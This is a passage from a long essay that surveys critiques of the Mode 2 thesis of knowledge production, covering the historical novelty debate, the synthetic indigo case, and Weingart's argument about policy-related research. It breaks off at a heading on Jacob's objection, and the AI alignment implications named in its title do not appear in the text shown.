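# Critiques of the Mode 2 thesis of knowledge production, and what they imply for AI alignment research

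## What the Mode 2 thesis claims

Mode 2 is a term from the sociology of science for research that people from several kinds of organisation carry out together on a practical problem. Its counterpart, Mode 1, is research within academic disciplines, where specialists in universities set the problems and judge the results. Both terms come from *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994), by Michael Gibbons, Camille Limoges, Helga Nowotny, Simon Schwartzman, Peter Scott and Martin Trow. The Mode 2 thesis is the book's claim that Mode 2 was a distinct and new way of producing knowledge and that it was growing.

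The thesis found a large audience. Hessels and van Lente (2010), in *The Mixed Blessing of Mode 2 Knowledge Production*, reported that the book had been cited almost 1,900 times in scientific journals. Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons (2003), in *‘Mode 2’ Revisited*, remarked that the people with most to gain had welcomed the thesis most warmly. Civil servants wanted better ways to tie science to innovation, and nurse researchers used the idea to loosen their subordination to medical research. Scientists in established disciplines were the most sceptical.

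Gibbons and colleagues used "Mode 1" to mean the whole set of ideas, methods, values and norms that spread the model of Newtonian physics to one field after another, not only a type of institution. Those norms determine which problems matter, who may practise science and what good science is. Because many people use "science" to mean exactly Mode 1, Gibbons and colleagues used "knowledge" and "practitioners" when they described Mode 2. They added that they did not mean to suggest that Mode 2 practitioners ignore scientific method.

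Gibbons and colleagues argue that Mode 2 grew out of the success of Mode 1. After the Second World War, universities trained more researchers than the disciplines could employ. Many of these graduates went to government laboratories, companies, think tanks and consultancies, where they did competent research and could judge the universities' work. Fast travel and telecommunications then connected these places. Demand for knowledge also rose, because firms facing international competition needed specialist knowledge that was often too expensive to produce alone, and public worry about the environment, health and privacy brought in groups who wanted a say in research. Gibbons and colleagues called this parallel growth of supply and demand the core of their thesis. The first chapter of *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994) adds a cause from inside the universities: scientists who had to win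 grants from many funders learned to translate their interests into other people's agendas, and their ties to a single discipline loosened.

### The five attributes

Mode 2 research takes place in a **context of application**, the whole setting in which problems arise, researchers develop methods, and people use the results. The thesis illustrates this with the hypersonic aircraft, a plane that would take off normally, reach satellite speeds and return to earth. Beyond Mach 6 its engine has to burn fuel in a supersonic airstream, and in the early 1990s engineers had little to guide them. No ground facility could reproduce the necessary speeds, pressures and temperatures together, and wind-tunnel experiments lasted only a few seconds. Simulations relied on large approximations, partly because nobody had a predictive law for turbulence. Many results from the threshold of Mach 5 did not hold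 above it. Many hypersonic programmes therefore concentrated on producing instruments, techniques and data, a phase that the thesis places before both basic and applied research.

The example explains why Gibbons and colleagues denied that "context of application" is a new phrase for applied science. Applied science uses existing knowledge, and the aircraft's designers had too little of it. Gibbons and colleagues made the same point about chemical engineering, aeronautical engineering and computer science, which came into being because the relevant science was missing. (All of these later settled into universities and began to work in the style of Mode 1, so a practical origin is not enough to make a field Mode 2.) They also meant something wider than product development. In Mode 2, the parties with an interest in the outcome negotiate over the work from the beginning, and they may come from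 industry, government or society at large. Finally, the term "applied science" implies that disciplines produce basic findings first and others draw on them later. Gibbons and colleagues thought that in computing, materials, biomedical and environmental research, theory increasingly came out of the practical work itself.

In the Mode 2 thesis, **transdisciplinarity** means combining theories and methods around a problem without resting on existing disciplines, often with people from outside universities. A team of specialists who each contribute their own part does not qualify, because the members must develop a common framework as they work, with its own theory and methods. The result can't easily be separated into, for example, a physics part and a chemistry part. Designed materials are one example. Researchers build a material atom by atom to meet a specification, so discovery and fabrication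 are part of the same design process. Participants learn the results by taking part and carry them to the next problem, while journals and conferences play a smaller role, which makes Mode 2 hard to detect by counting publications.

The third attribute is the **diversity of the sites** where research happens and of the people who do it. Temporary teams form around a problem and then dissolve, but the network of contacts persists. Jacob (2001) illustrated this in *Managing the Institutionalisation of Mode 2 Knowledge Production* with composites of real institutes in Sweden and Britain. One was a four-year management research programme funded by a public research council and a group of companies. Its doctoral students all held jobs in companies and studied part-time. Two universities shared formal responsibility for them, and most of their supervisors did not belong to the programme.

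**Reflexivity** means that researchers consider the social consequences of their work, and the views of the people it affects, during the research. Gibbons and colleagues expected practical work to make scientists more sensitive to these matters, though they admitted that this is contrary to what people usually assume. They reasoned that a practical problem has no purely technical answer, because carrying out any solution involves other people's values. They gave the example of the push for "clean" technologies, which aims at public health and stable ecosystems as well as commercial gain, and in which people dispute what an economic benefit is and who should receive it. They thought researchers in such fields could not work effectively without trying to see the problem from the standpoint of everyone involved.

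The last attribute is **wider quality control**. In Mode 1, peers from the discipline judge a contribution. In Mode 2, other people join them and ask whether a solution will compete in the market, justify its cost and be acceptable to the public. Nowotny and colleagues reported a modest example in *‘Mode 2’ Revisited*, the presence of "user" representatives beside scientists on British research councils. They became less confident about this attribute over time. In 1994 they saw no reason why wider judgement should mean lower quality, but nine years later they conceded that clear criteria of quality might no longer be available. A longer version of the same article, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons's *Re-Thinking Science: Mode 2 in Societal Context*, still kept scientific excellence as an indispensable criterion among several.

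### Six separate claims

The thesis contains at least six claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

1. The attributes exist: some present-day research has them.
2. They occur together and form one mode (the bundle claim).
3. They are new.
4. They are spreading, or even displacing Mode 1.
5. They change what counts as knowledge.
6. They are welcome.

A handful of good cases would establish claim 1. Claim 2, the bundle claim, needs much more evidence, and the thesis depends on it, because Gibbons and colleagues held that the trends amount to a transformation only in combination. In their account, the attributes support one another, since work on a practical problem draws in different skills and organisations, and new forms of quality control then hold the arrangement together. But they allowed that not every instance of Mode 2 has all five attributes, and their introduction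 gives no minimum number, so it is unclear which finding would count against claim 2.

Claim 3 depends on when Mode 1 began. Schiemann, in *An Epoch-Making Change*, reads the authors as equating Mode 1 with modern science since early modern times, and their references to Newton and the Scientific Revolution support that reading. Elsewhere they traced disciplinary structures and institutions back only to the turn of the nineteenth century. Saying that Mode 2 is new is a larger claim if the comparison is with four centuries of science rather than two. The authors also wrote in 1994 that the new practices might turn out not to differ enough to need a new label, and that the answer depended partly on more data.

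There are two versions of claim 4. In their introduction, Gibbons and colleagues wrote that Mode 2 supplements Mode 1 and does not supplant it, although they also called it irreversible. Their first chapter describes Mode 2 as "spreading across the entire landscape of science and technology". The publisher went further, describing a new mode as "replacing or reforming" established institutions and disciplines, and Jacob quoted that sentence from the back cover as the authors' own claim. Evidence that Mode 2 research has grown would support the version in the introduction, but it would not settle whether Mode 2 is displacing Mode 1. Gibbons and colleagues located the change in the newest fields, such as biotechnology, microelectronics, advanced materials and artificial intelligence. They were writing long before there was a field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue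 the goals and respect the limits that people intend.

The wording of claim 5 varies widely. The book says that Mode 2 practitioners follow scientific method, but also that the structures which validate knowledge in a discipline are "either lacking or dysfunctional" in transdisciplinary work, where different criteria of good research apply. *Mode 2 society and the emergence of context-sensitive science* (Gibbons, 2000) goes further, claiming that society's demands now reach into the "epistemological core" of science and that wider research practices will alter what it means to do good science. In this dispute, the epistemic core means the standards of evidence and inference by which scientists accept results. A funder can change which questions scientists study without changing those standards, so a change in funding or organisation does not establish claim 5 in its strong form.

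*The New Production of Knowledge* officially declines to make claim 6. It passes no judgement on whether the trends are good or bad, and it calls Mode 2 neither superior nor inferior to Mode 1. Yet its introduction also tells governments to make national institutions more permeable and warns that they will neglect the management of competition and collaboration "to their cost". Gibbons, by 2000 the head of an international association of universities, wrote that universities needed to adapt. One can give such advice without liking the trend, as an engineer can recommend flood defences. But the longer version of Nowotny and colleagues' 2003 article describes the knowledge that emerges from Mode 2 as "arguably" superior to the traditional kind, which makes it harder to see them as neutral.

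### What *Re-Thinking Science* added

Three of the original six authors, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons, extended the argument in *Re-Thinking Science* (2001), which they regarded, like the first book, as a reflective essay. They wanted to repair what they saw as a weakness of the 1994 book, its neglect of society, so they placed Mode 2 science inside a "Mode 2 society" in which the borders between state, market, culture and science had become porous. They replaced the single context of application with degrees of contextualisation, meaning how far society shapes the research. Contextualisation is weak in national research programmes, which have to simplify both the science and the social setting to succeed. It is strong where science and society respond closely to each other, as when ideas interact with a movement such as feminism or environmentalism. Most Mode 2 work lies in between. They called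 the place where this happens the agora, after the Greek word for a public square. It is partly market and partly political forum, and in it experts, organisations and members of the public raise problems and argue over solutions. At best, this produces socially robust knowledge. Gibbons defined this as knowledge likely to be reliable outside the laboratory as well as inside it, while *‘Mode 2’ Revisited* ties it to who decides, since wider communities of producers and users now help to determine whether knowledge is valid. A vaccine that works well outside the laboratory could meet the first definition but not the second if the public had no part in judging it.

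### Who disputes which claim

Jacob divided the early critics into those who found too little systematic evidence for Mode 2, such as Peter Weingart and Benoît Godin, and those who thought the thesis exaggerated the historical contrast, such as Ben Martin. The critics can be sorted more finely by which of the six claims they dispute.

Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff dispute claim 3, novelty, as do the sociologist Steve Fuller and Olle Edqvist, a writer on Swedish research policy. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff proposed the rival Triple Helix model, in which university, industry and government stay distinct while their relations create a new layer of organisations. Weingart, a German sociologist of science, is the main opponent of claims 4 and 5. Nowotny and colleagues treated the objection to claim 5 as one of the two most substantial they had met because, if correct, it would undermine their whole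 thesis. Jacob believed they had conceded the point in *Re-Thinking Science*, but the sentence she quoted concerns one theory of the "knowledge society" they were discussing, and they went on to defend claim 5.

In *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, Hessels and van Lente challenge the bundle claim. They accept that Mode 2 picks out important trends but want researchers to study each one separately. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, had earlier questioned whether the attributes cohere. Godin and the sociologist Terry Shinn concentrate on claim 6, which they think the Mode 2 authors make while appearing only to describe. Both also find the evidence for the thesis thin. John Ziman, a physicist who wrote about science as an institution, disputed claim 6 more directly, fearing that the changes were real and bad for science.

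## The historical argument that Mode 2 is not new

Critics who dispute the novelty of Mode 2 research mostly accept that it exists. But the thesis describes a shift from Mode 1 to Mode 2, which requires that Mode 1 dominated at some earlier time. In every period when it might have, historians find people working on practical problems in workshops, academies, companies and government institutes, often with university scholars. So either no shift took place, or Mode 1 dominated only briefly and research is now returning to an older pattern.

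If there was no shift, the claim that Mode 2 is spreading is false, but if there was a return, research has changed in recent decades and the thesis is wrong only in calling Mode 2 new. Critics disagree about which happened, partly because they date Mode 1 differently. Gibbons and colleagues left the dates open, so this section takes the periods one at a time.

### Science before the disciplines

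Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff make the claim most directly, calling Mode 2 "the original format of science before its academic institutionalization in the nineteenth century". As evidence of how early science was organised, they first cite Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century French friar who held the European scientific community together through visits and letters. Academies of science did the same for towns and countries. As evidence that early science had practical aims, they cite the sociologist Robert Merton, whose 1938 dissertation, by their account, traced 40 to 60 per cent of seventeenth-century discoveries to problems in fields such as navigation and mining. They also cite German pharmaceutical science of the same century and a British government-sponsored competition for a reliable method of navigation at sea.

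For the view that networks and informal "invisible colleges" were the original basis of science, they refer to Weingart and to Godin's article "Writing Performative History" (1998). (The word "performative" in Godin's title concerns a different complaint. As Brandão and Bagattolli explain, he meant that some writers propose a new organisation of knowledge while helping to put it in place.)

Universities were marginal to much of this, and very little Mode 1 research took place in them in 1700. Fuller, in a chapter of *Science under Pressure* (Danish Institute for Studies in Research and Research Policy, 2001), remarked that universities were rarely the source of discoveries or inventions during the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions, though they helped turn them into accepted knowledge. McNeely (2009), in *Current Trends in Knowledge Production*, calls the leading institution from 1500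 to 1750 the "republic of letters", meaning correspondence, printed books, journals, museums and learned academies. It kept scholars in contact while the wars of religion turned universities into training grounds for one church or another. By the late 1700s, he writes, many universities were intellectual backwaters.

This is a serious problem for the version of the thesis in which Mode 1 means all science since Newton, but it is weaker evidence that Mode 2 itself is old. By Merton's figure, roughly half of the discoveries had no practical origin, which suggests a mixture. A practical origin is also not enough to make a field Mode 2, as chemical engineering showed.

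Transdisciplinarity is even harder to find in the seventeenth century, because there were no disciplines in the modern sense for Mersenne's correspondents to work outside. The early cases do show that research had practical aims and was spread across many sites before the research university existed.

### Whether Mode 1 was ever more than an ideology

If Mode 2 came first, the idea of a science separate from society needs an explanation. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff argue that Mode 1 is "a construct" that scientists built to justify their autonomy when science was a fragile institution. They support this with three American episodes.

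In the late nineteenth century, industrialists gave large fortunes to universities, and many academics feared that these donors would hire and fire professors and decide which topics were acceptable. The physicist Henry Rowland responded with the doctrine that any outside interference would harm science, and he promoted pure research through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Meanwhile, the land-grant universities, which Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff say included MIT, were pursuing more practical research. The two kinds of university existed side by side for decades.

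The second episode is Merton's account of the norms of science, published in 1942. The norms included scepticism and universalism, the principle that a claim's truth does not depend on who makes it. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff read them as a defence of science against the Nazi doctrine of race and Lysenko's attack on genetics in the Soviet Union. Sociologists nevertheless used them for many years as the starting point for empirical work on how scientists behave. Merton himself had earlier traced many discoveries to mining and navigation.

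Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the war, wanted public funding to continue in peacetime. The first draft of his 1945 report followed the British practice of funding universities in proportion to their student numbers, which would have sent much of the money to the big state universities of the Midwest. The final report instead introduced peer review, adapted from the practice of private foundations in the 1920s and 1930s. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff argue that this favoured the universities already at the top, because their scientists would sit on the committees.

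The Bush episode counts against the word "construct", though. If the doctrine of pure science helped decide which universities received federal money, it shaped research as well as justifying it. Vessuri (2000), in *Mode 2 or the Emblematic Disestablishment of Science*, gives a more balanced account. She agrees that scientists were partly defending themselves. Applied science developed alongside the disciplines in the nineteenth century, yet scientists presented useful technology as a product of independently developed theory to protect their newly won autonomy. But she also describes a real change in institutions. The research university based on Wilhelm von Humboldt's ideas separated science from its application, and from then on science served society only indirectly.

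McNeely shows how German scholars founded specialised seminars, first in biblical and classical philology and later in fields from history to chemistry and psychology. The German states competed for professors, which gave scholars an incentive to create their own specialities. Johns Hopkins and other American universities adopted the system and added departments and undergraduate majors. The PhD, the specialist journal, the academic conference and the academic job market became a standard package in much of the world, and thousands of people made their careers within it.

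Mode 1 did exist from the nineteenth century onwards, but Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff show that it never covered all research and that its defenders exaggerated its independence.

Mode 1 was also short-lived in some fields. Sulkunen, in *The Relevance of Relevance*, dates the period of relatively rigid disciplines in the social sciences from about 1900 to the last third of the twentieth century, and calls it "astonishingly short". His main example of Mode 1 is the sociology that accompanied state planning in post-war Europe. Sociologists set their own standards and accepted judgement only from other sociologists, while governments wanted their results to use in welfare and industrial policy. A discipline can evidently control the quality of its research while outsiders supply the demand for it, so the two modes differ less sharply than the thesis suggests.

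### The post-war decades as an exception

A more moderate version of the historical argument is that Mode 1 did dominate, but only for a time. Jacob reports that Ben Martin, a British science policy researcher, held that university research has never followed a single set of practices, and suggested that universities may now be restoring a balance between the two modes after some decades in which Mode 1 had too much weight.

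Edqvist came to a similar view from the history of Swedish research policy. As Nowotny and colleagues summarise his article, he found layers of policy from three periods. Policymakers treated science as the motor of progress in the 1940s, as a solver of problems in the 1960s, and as a strategic opportunity in the 1990s. He thought that over the longer run distributed research had been the norm and academic science the "recent interloper".

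This version explains why the thesis seemed right to so many people. A scientist who trained in 1960 would have seen a real change by 1990, which a historian whose account began in 1880 could see as the end of an unusual period. Martin therefore concedes more to Gibbons and colleagues than Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff do. He can accept that Mode 2 has recently grown at the expense of Mode 1, and disputes only that it is new.

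The post-war decades may not have been so exceptional. At the Danish seminar behind *Science under Pressure*, the historian Helge Kragh, speaking about the physical sciences, challenged the view that research after 1945 differs radically from earlier research. Van Rooij's *Knowledge, money and data* (2011) follows eight types of laboratory through the twentieth century and argues that a fragmented literature has given the impression that one type dominated or became more important than the rest. Industrial and government laboratories still existed in 1950, when universities were flourishing. This makes the Mode 2 thesis less secure, because it concerns research as a whole and can't use universities alone as its starting point. Martin's suggestion is unaffected, since it concerns the balance within universities.

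Whether Mode 2 is a return to an older arrangement also affects how long it is likely to last. Gibbons and colleagues called Mode 2 irreversible, and the causes they gave, such as mass higher education, do not look likely to reverse. But the French historian Dominique Pestre objected in 2003 that their two books gave too little weight to political and social choices. Nowotny and colleagues agreed, and named the neglect of power relationships as one of the most significant weaknesses in both books. If governments shifted the balance towards academic science in 1945 and later shifted it back, they could shift it again.

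Funding rules can also change how research looks without changing the research. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff describe how Columbia University, needing to renew its chemistry facilities, hired a Washington lobbying firm. On the firm's advice, the university relabelled its chemistry department "The National Center for Excellence in Chemistry", and it then received a special federal appropriation. An observer counting new research centres would have recorded one more, although it was the same department with the same chemists.

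### Scoring a historical case

In *The Governance of Science* (2000), Fuller complained that the Mode 2 thesis makes Mode 1 look centuries older than Mode 2. He argued that both became institutions in the decades when the disciplines took shape, Mode 1 in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and Mode 2 in the fourth. He pointed to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes, German research institutes funded jointly by the state, industry and universities, which he placed a century before their present-day equivalents. His dates are a little early, as the first of these institutes opened in 1912.

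More importantly, joint funding reveals little about how the scientists worked. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society built its institutes around eminent researchers and gave them wide freedom to choose their problems, which is close to the Mode 1 ideal. A historical precedent is convincing only if it resembles Mode 2 in more than its funding sources.

The German dye industry offers a fuller test. It was among the first industries to employ research chemists in large numbers, and it belongs to the development that *Organized capitalism and organized science* describes, in which large managerial firms drew scientific knowledge into production and later into management and marketing. (One case can only prove so much. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff note that Marx based a general thesis about science-based industry on the dye industry alone.)

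The most ambitious project in the industry was synthetic indigo. Adolf Baeyer, a professor in Munich, had made the blue dye in his laboratory by 1880, and the chemical company BASF acquired rights to his patents. His methods were too expensive to compete with plant indigo, most of which came from India. In 1890 Karl Heumann, at the polytechnic in Zurich, found another route. BASF's chemists and engineers then spent much of the decade making it cheap enough. They needed a new way to produce the starting material from coal tar and a better process for making sulphuric acid. The company began selling the dye in 1897, after spending about 18 million marks.

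The project clearly had a context of application, since the problem came from the dye market and the price of raw materials determined which reactions were worth studying. The chemistry of 1880 was not sufficient, so the project had to produce new science as well as apply what was known. It falls short of what Gibbons and colleagues had in mind in one respect, because a company and some professors negotiated over the work and nobody represented society at large.

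The sites were also diverse, with a university, a polytechnic, a company laboratory and a factory all contributing. Vessuri treats such arrangements as a sign that the economic and political conditions behind Mode 2 have been changing since the nineteenth century, when technical schools gained a new status and firms began to set up their own laboratories.

Whether the work was transdisciplinary is doubtful. It combined chemistry, engineering and dyers' practical knowledge, but most of the theory came from organic chemistry, an established discipline. A reader of the patents could fairly easily separate the chemist's contribution from the engineer's, which should not be possible with a transdisciplinary result.

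The case partly fits Mode 2's wider quality control. BASF had to consider whether the dye would sell and what it would cost to make. Dyers who were used to the plant product also judged it strictly, but public acceptance played no comparable part.

Reflexivity is the attribute with the least support. Synthetic indigo destroyed most of the Indian indigo trade and the livelihoods of many planters and farm workers. Reflexive research would have considered these people while the chemists were still designing the process, but BASF saw plant indigo as competition.

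The indigo case therefore clearly has two of the five attributes, partly has wider quality control, and has very little transdisciplinarity or reflexivity. This refutes the idea that companies and universities only recently began to share problem-driven research, but not the claim that the combination of all five attributes is new.

This does little to defend the claim that Mode 2 is new, because Gibbons and colleagues did not require all five attributes in every case. If two or three are enough, Mode 2 already existed in Ludwigshafen in the 1890s. If all five are necessary, their own examples need checking as strictly as BASF. For an aircraft project like the hypersonic one, that would require evidence that the engineers took account of the people it affected.

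Quality control that extends beyond scientific peers has an even older precedent in Britain's longitude prize. The board that Parliament set up in 1714 to judge methods of finding longitude at sea included naval officers and politicians as well as astronomers, and a method had to work on an actual voyage. Reflexivity is harder to find in the early cases, so it is the feature of Mode 2 most likely to be new.

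### Novelty of kind and novelty of degree

Nowotny and colleagues conceded in 2003 that the diversity of sites where knowledge is produced is "not especially new", since research communities have always crossed national and cultural boundaries. But they argued that the dynamics have changed. They thought the shift from meetings, letters and telephones to instantaneous contact was eroding the orderly hierarchies that the slower technologies had imposed. They also argued that research communities are now open to think tanks, management consultants and activist groups.

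Contact is certainly faster, but that could strengthen Mode 1 and Mode 2 alike, since e-mail connects two particle physicists as quickly as it connects a company with a patients' group. The reply depends on the further claim that fast communication weakens hierarchies, for which Nowotny and colleagues offered no measurement. One could test this claim by checking whether leading universities' share of grants and citations falls as communication improves.

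A historical example from McNeely points the other way. He describes how books and journals multiplied in the eighteenth century and seemed likely to leave the universities behind, but scholars then returned to the universities and became more specialised than before. He thinks the German seminars attracted them by offering face-to-face study, which print could not provide.

The argument about open frontiers is better because it concerns who takes part, but it applies to some newcomers more than others. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff point out that a consulting firm assembles people to solve one client's problem and then disperses them, so it is poorly placed to carry on a research programme in which each result builds on the last. Gibbons and colleagues relied on the lasting network of contacts to make up for this. Activist groups matter more to whether Mode 2 is new, because they could bring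 in the views of people affected by the research, which BASF's project lacked.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two meanings of "new". Research is new in kind if it has a feature, or combination of features, that earlier research lacked, and new in degree if something old has become more common. *An Epoch-Making Change* compares several recent claims that science has undergone an epochal break, including Mode 2, and finds that they all define the new science by contrast with modern science as it developed up to the second half of the twentieth century. Such a contrast implies a difference in kind.

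A single good historical case is enough to refute the claim that Mode 2 is a new kind of knowledge production. The dye industry and the seventeenth-century academies show that practical aims and mixed sites are not new. A supporter of the thesis could still argue that some combination of features is new, but would have to specify the combination, look for it in the earlier cases most likely to have it, and fail to find it. The 1994 book does not include such a search.

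Old examples of Mode 2 research prove almost nothing against the claim that it plays a larger role than it used to. Industrial laboratories could exist in 1890 and still be far more important in 1990. Supporting the claim requires a count over time that uses the same definitions throughout. The count must also measure Mode 2 research as a share of all research, because nearly every kind of research grew after 1945, including disciplinary research.

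Deichmann, in *The changing primacy of science and technology*, sees a shift from basic to applied science at universities and cites the sharp rise in university patenting during the 1980s. This is evidence of change that anyone arguing for complete continuity has to explain. But patents are evidence of commercial intent, and only weak evidence of transdisciplinarity or reflexivity. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 also gave American universities a new legal reason to patent by letting them own inventions made with federal money. Deichmann attributes the present emphasis on application mainly to free-market ideology, an explanation closer to Pestre's political choices than to the growth of supply and demand described in the 1994 book.

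Gibbons and colleagues relied on the possibility that a large enough difference of degree might become a difference of kind. They wrote that one may speak of a new form "when enough things are done differently". That is reasonable in principle. For example, adding one user representative to a research council's panel of scientists is a small adjustment, while letting users reject proposals the scientists have approved changes the rule by which research gets funded. But Gibbons and colleagues never said how much difference would be enough, and without a threshold any increase can count as confirmation of the thesis.

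Most official statistics on research begin after the Second World War, within the period that Martin regards as unusual. A rise in Mode 2 since 1950 or 1980 therefore fits his view that research is returning to an earlier balance as well as it fits the Mode 2 thesis. Distinguishing between the two would require comparable figures from before 1914.

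## Weingart's argument that the change is confined to policy-related research

In his 1997 article *From "Finalization" to "Mode 2": Old Wine in New Bottles?*, Peter Weingart accepted that some research had changed in roughly the way Gibbons and colleagues described. His main objection was that the change had occurred mostly in policy-related research, meaning fields such as environmental science and risk assessment, whose results governments use to make or defend decisions. This objection does not depend on how people did research before 1914.

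Weingart argued that policy-related fields changed because governments had come to rely on science, which drew scientists into political conflict. Specialists in knot theory or Latin grammar seldom face that pressure, so there is little reason to expect the same changes in their work. Weingart therefore thought Gibbons and colleagues were wrong to generalise from policy-related fields to science as a whole. He also doubted that the change went very deep even in those fields, because it affected how research is organised more than the standards by which scientists accept results.

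### Finalization theory

The "old wine" of Weingart's title is finalization theory, which Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn developed in Germany in the 1970s. As Mayntz and Schimank explain in *Linking Theory and Practice* (1998), the theory divides a research field's development into three phases. In the first, researchers have no shared theory. In the second, they have one and work to develop it, and in the third, it is essentially complete. Outside demands do harm in the first two phases. In the third, scientists need practical goals to choose among several equally interesting directions, so those goals guide the further growth of theory.

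The idea that theory increasingly came out of practical work was therefore about twenty years old when Gibbons and colleagues wrote about it. An important difference is that, according to finalization theory, practical goals are useful once a field's theory is mature, whereas the hypersonic aircraft was meant to illustrate productive research where the theory was missing. Under finalization theory, such a programme would be a bad risk.

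The political reception had changed much more than the idea. In his 2009 farewell lecture at Bielefeld, *Wissenschaftssoziologie als Gesellschaftsdiagnose*, Weingart recalled that opponents from the political right to the liberal centre attacked finalization theory as a threat to free science and compared it with Lysenkoism. After the Cold War, governments were eager to bring universities and industry together quickly. This may help explain why policymakers found the Mode 2 thesis new and welcome.

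Mayntz and Schimank report that later studies of energy, environmental and cancer research supported the basic idea of finalization but qualified it so heavily that it lost its clear design. Governments care about all three fields, which fits Weingart's view of where outside influence is strongest. But studies of such fields alone can't show that outside influence is weak elsewhere.

### Two linked processes

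Weingart called the first of his two processes the scientification of politics, in which politicians increasingly depend on scientists to discover problems as well as solve them. For example, he noted in *The moment of truth for science* (2002) that pollution became a political issue only after scientists found the insecticide DDT in the food chain. The more often governments consult scientists, the more scientists define the problems that governments then ask them to solve.

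The politicisation of science follows from this. Once a scientific finding can decide whether a power station opens, people with a stake in the decision look for experts who will support them. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, experts contradicted one another in public hearings, and Weingart thought this destroyed the image of science as an institution with no interests but its own. After the Chernobyl explosion seven years later, a politician ate salad on national television to try to prove that the fallout had not affected vegetables. Every side could now find its own experts, and controversies intensified without making political decisions more rational.

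Governments kept consulting advisers even though those advisers had lost so much authority. *Scientific expertise and political accountability*, another of Weingart's papers, treats this as a paradox. In 2002 he explained it by arguing that governments have no alternative to scientific expertise. In his farewell lecture, he added that individual experts had lost authority while appeals to scientific evidence had become more powerful than ever. Disagreement among experts creates a demand for more experts, so the two processes can keep each other going.

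### Climate research as an example

Weingart used climate research to show how scientists, politicians and journalists come to depend on one another. The *New York Times* reported results by the NASA scientist James Hansen before *Science* published his article, and warned of unprecedented warming and rising seas. Hansen later testified to Congress. Senator Timothy Wirth organised the media coverage, and Congress gave climate research more money.

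Germany's national physical society warned of a climate catastrophe in 1986, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* printed a picture of Cologne Cathedral sinking into the sea. A government commission began work the next year and recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 25 to 30 per cent by 2005. Parliament committed to 25 per cent, and climate research gained permanent institutions and continued funding.

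Up to this point, the case mostly shows scientification, as scientists raised the alarm and politicians adopted their definition of the problem. But a target that large affects energy prices and the future of coal mining, so climate findings now had consequences that people would fight over. Weingart later complained that the media presented climate change as an evenly balanced controversy regardless of the state of the scientific debate.

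Climate research in 1990 had several attributes of Mode 2. It addressed a practical problem, government agencies worked on it alongside universities, and politicians and journalists influenced which research received support. Weingart's two processes can explain these features without a new mode of knowledge production. They explain transdisciplinarity less well, because politicians can pay physicists, biologists and economists to work together but can't make them produce a common theory.

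Weingart thought many new fields follow the same course. Scientists warn of a danger, promise solutions and receive funding, and then the field becomes more specialised, more abstract and less relevant to the original problem. If so, policy-related fields tend to move towards Mode 1, as chemical engineering did, and the change that Gibbons and colleagues called irreversible is often temporary. Climate research partly fits this pattern. It has become highly specialised, but governments still use its projections to set targets.

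Weingart's account also concentrates on how scientists compete for money and attention. It leaves out the important fact that climate scientists' warnings were broadly correct, since the planet has warmed and the seas have risen. A history of the field's funding can explain why so many people came to study the climate, but it can't explain why they were right.

### Organisation and the epistemic core

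Weingart's argument depends on separating how research is organised from its epistemic core. If politicisation also changed the standards of evidence, policy-related research would be a new way of producing knowledge, and the only remaining question would be how far it had spread.

Mayntz and Schimank describe how earlier followers of Merton and of the philosopher Karl Popper sharply separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification". They held that money and politics could affect whether anyone made discoveries in a field, but only theoretical arguments and data could settle whether a finding was true. Weingart's argument works with a less strict division, in which political pressure usually changes what scientists study and who uses their results, but not what they accept as evidence.

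Weingart's later chapter *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?* gives an example from Germany under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. A Green minister was unhappy that the national commission on biological safety was friendly towards genetically modified organisms. The ministry kept the commission but added new criteria, such as ethics and the protection of consumers and conventional farmers, and divided it into two panels. One panel remained responsible for work on genetically modified products. The other dealt with their distribution and had to apply the new criteria.

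This is a clear case of wider quality control in a policy-related field. But the ministry also wanted to keep the old commission's scientific reputation, which would have been worth little if people no longer valued scientific standards. The new criteria concerned whether products should reach farms and shops. A biologist could still use the same methods as before to show that a modified gene spreads to neighbouring plants.

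Weingart also gives a more general reason to expect the boundary between science and politics to last. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he argues that modern societies give different tasks to different institutions, so that politics is about power and science is about truth. He even takes the many metaphors for crossing the boundary, such as "trading zones", as evidence that it is "ironclad". This part of the argument is weak, because people also need words for crossing a boundary that is easy to cross.

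### The reply that the core is empty or crowded

Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons responded to the objection in *Re-Thinking Science*. Weingart quotes them at length to show that they gave contextualisation two meanings. One concerns research priorities and funding agencies' policies, and the other concerns how science "really" works. They asked how the first affects the second, and whether science has a hard epistemological core that nobody can change without destroying what makes science work. They answered that the core "is empty", or perhaps more accurately "crowded and heterogeneous".

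In the longer version of their 2003 article, Nowotny and colleagues supported this with the example of other cultures adopting scientific ideas mainly as technical artefacts, without regard to the values that originally came with them. In such cases, they said, the core is empty. But this shows only that people can use the products of science without sharing its standards. Someone can use a mobile phone without knowing what counts as evidence in physics, but the physicists who made the phone possible needed to know.

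It is more plausible that the core is crowded with different standards. Mathematicians want proofs, epidemiologists accept statistical evidence from large groups of patients, and historians compare documents. Anyone who thinks that all scientists follow one method has to explain these differences. But a core with several standards is not empty, and these standards already differed within Mode 1. To establish that Mode 2 changes what counts as knowledge, Nowotny and colleagues would have to show that working in Mode 2 alters the standards or the balance between them.

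Nowotny and colleagues came closer to doing this when they argued that Mode 2 contributes new concepts and theories as well as new methods. They thought critics overlooked these contributions because they did not appear in disciplinary frameworks or in familiar products such as journal articles. Critics may have overlooked them, but producing new theories is different from changing the standards by which theories are judged.

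Weingart found the whole reply evasive. He complained that the book never clearly defines the core, and that it first says the autonomy of science and the reliability of its results will remain intact, then says near the end that the core is empty. He also thought it circular to say that reliable knowledge must be socially robust to remain reliable. The circularity matters because "reliable" can mean either true or trusted. For example, a vaccine becomes less useful if people refuse it, but it still protects those who take it.

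### Jacob's objection

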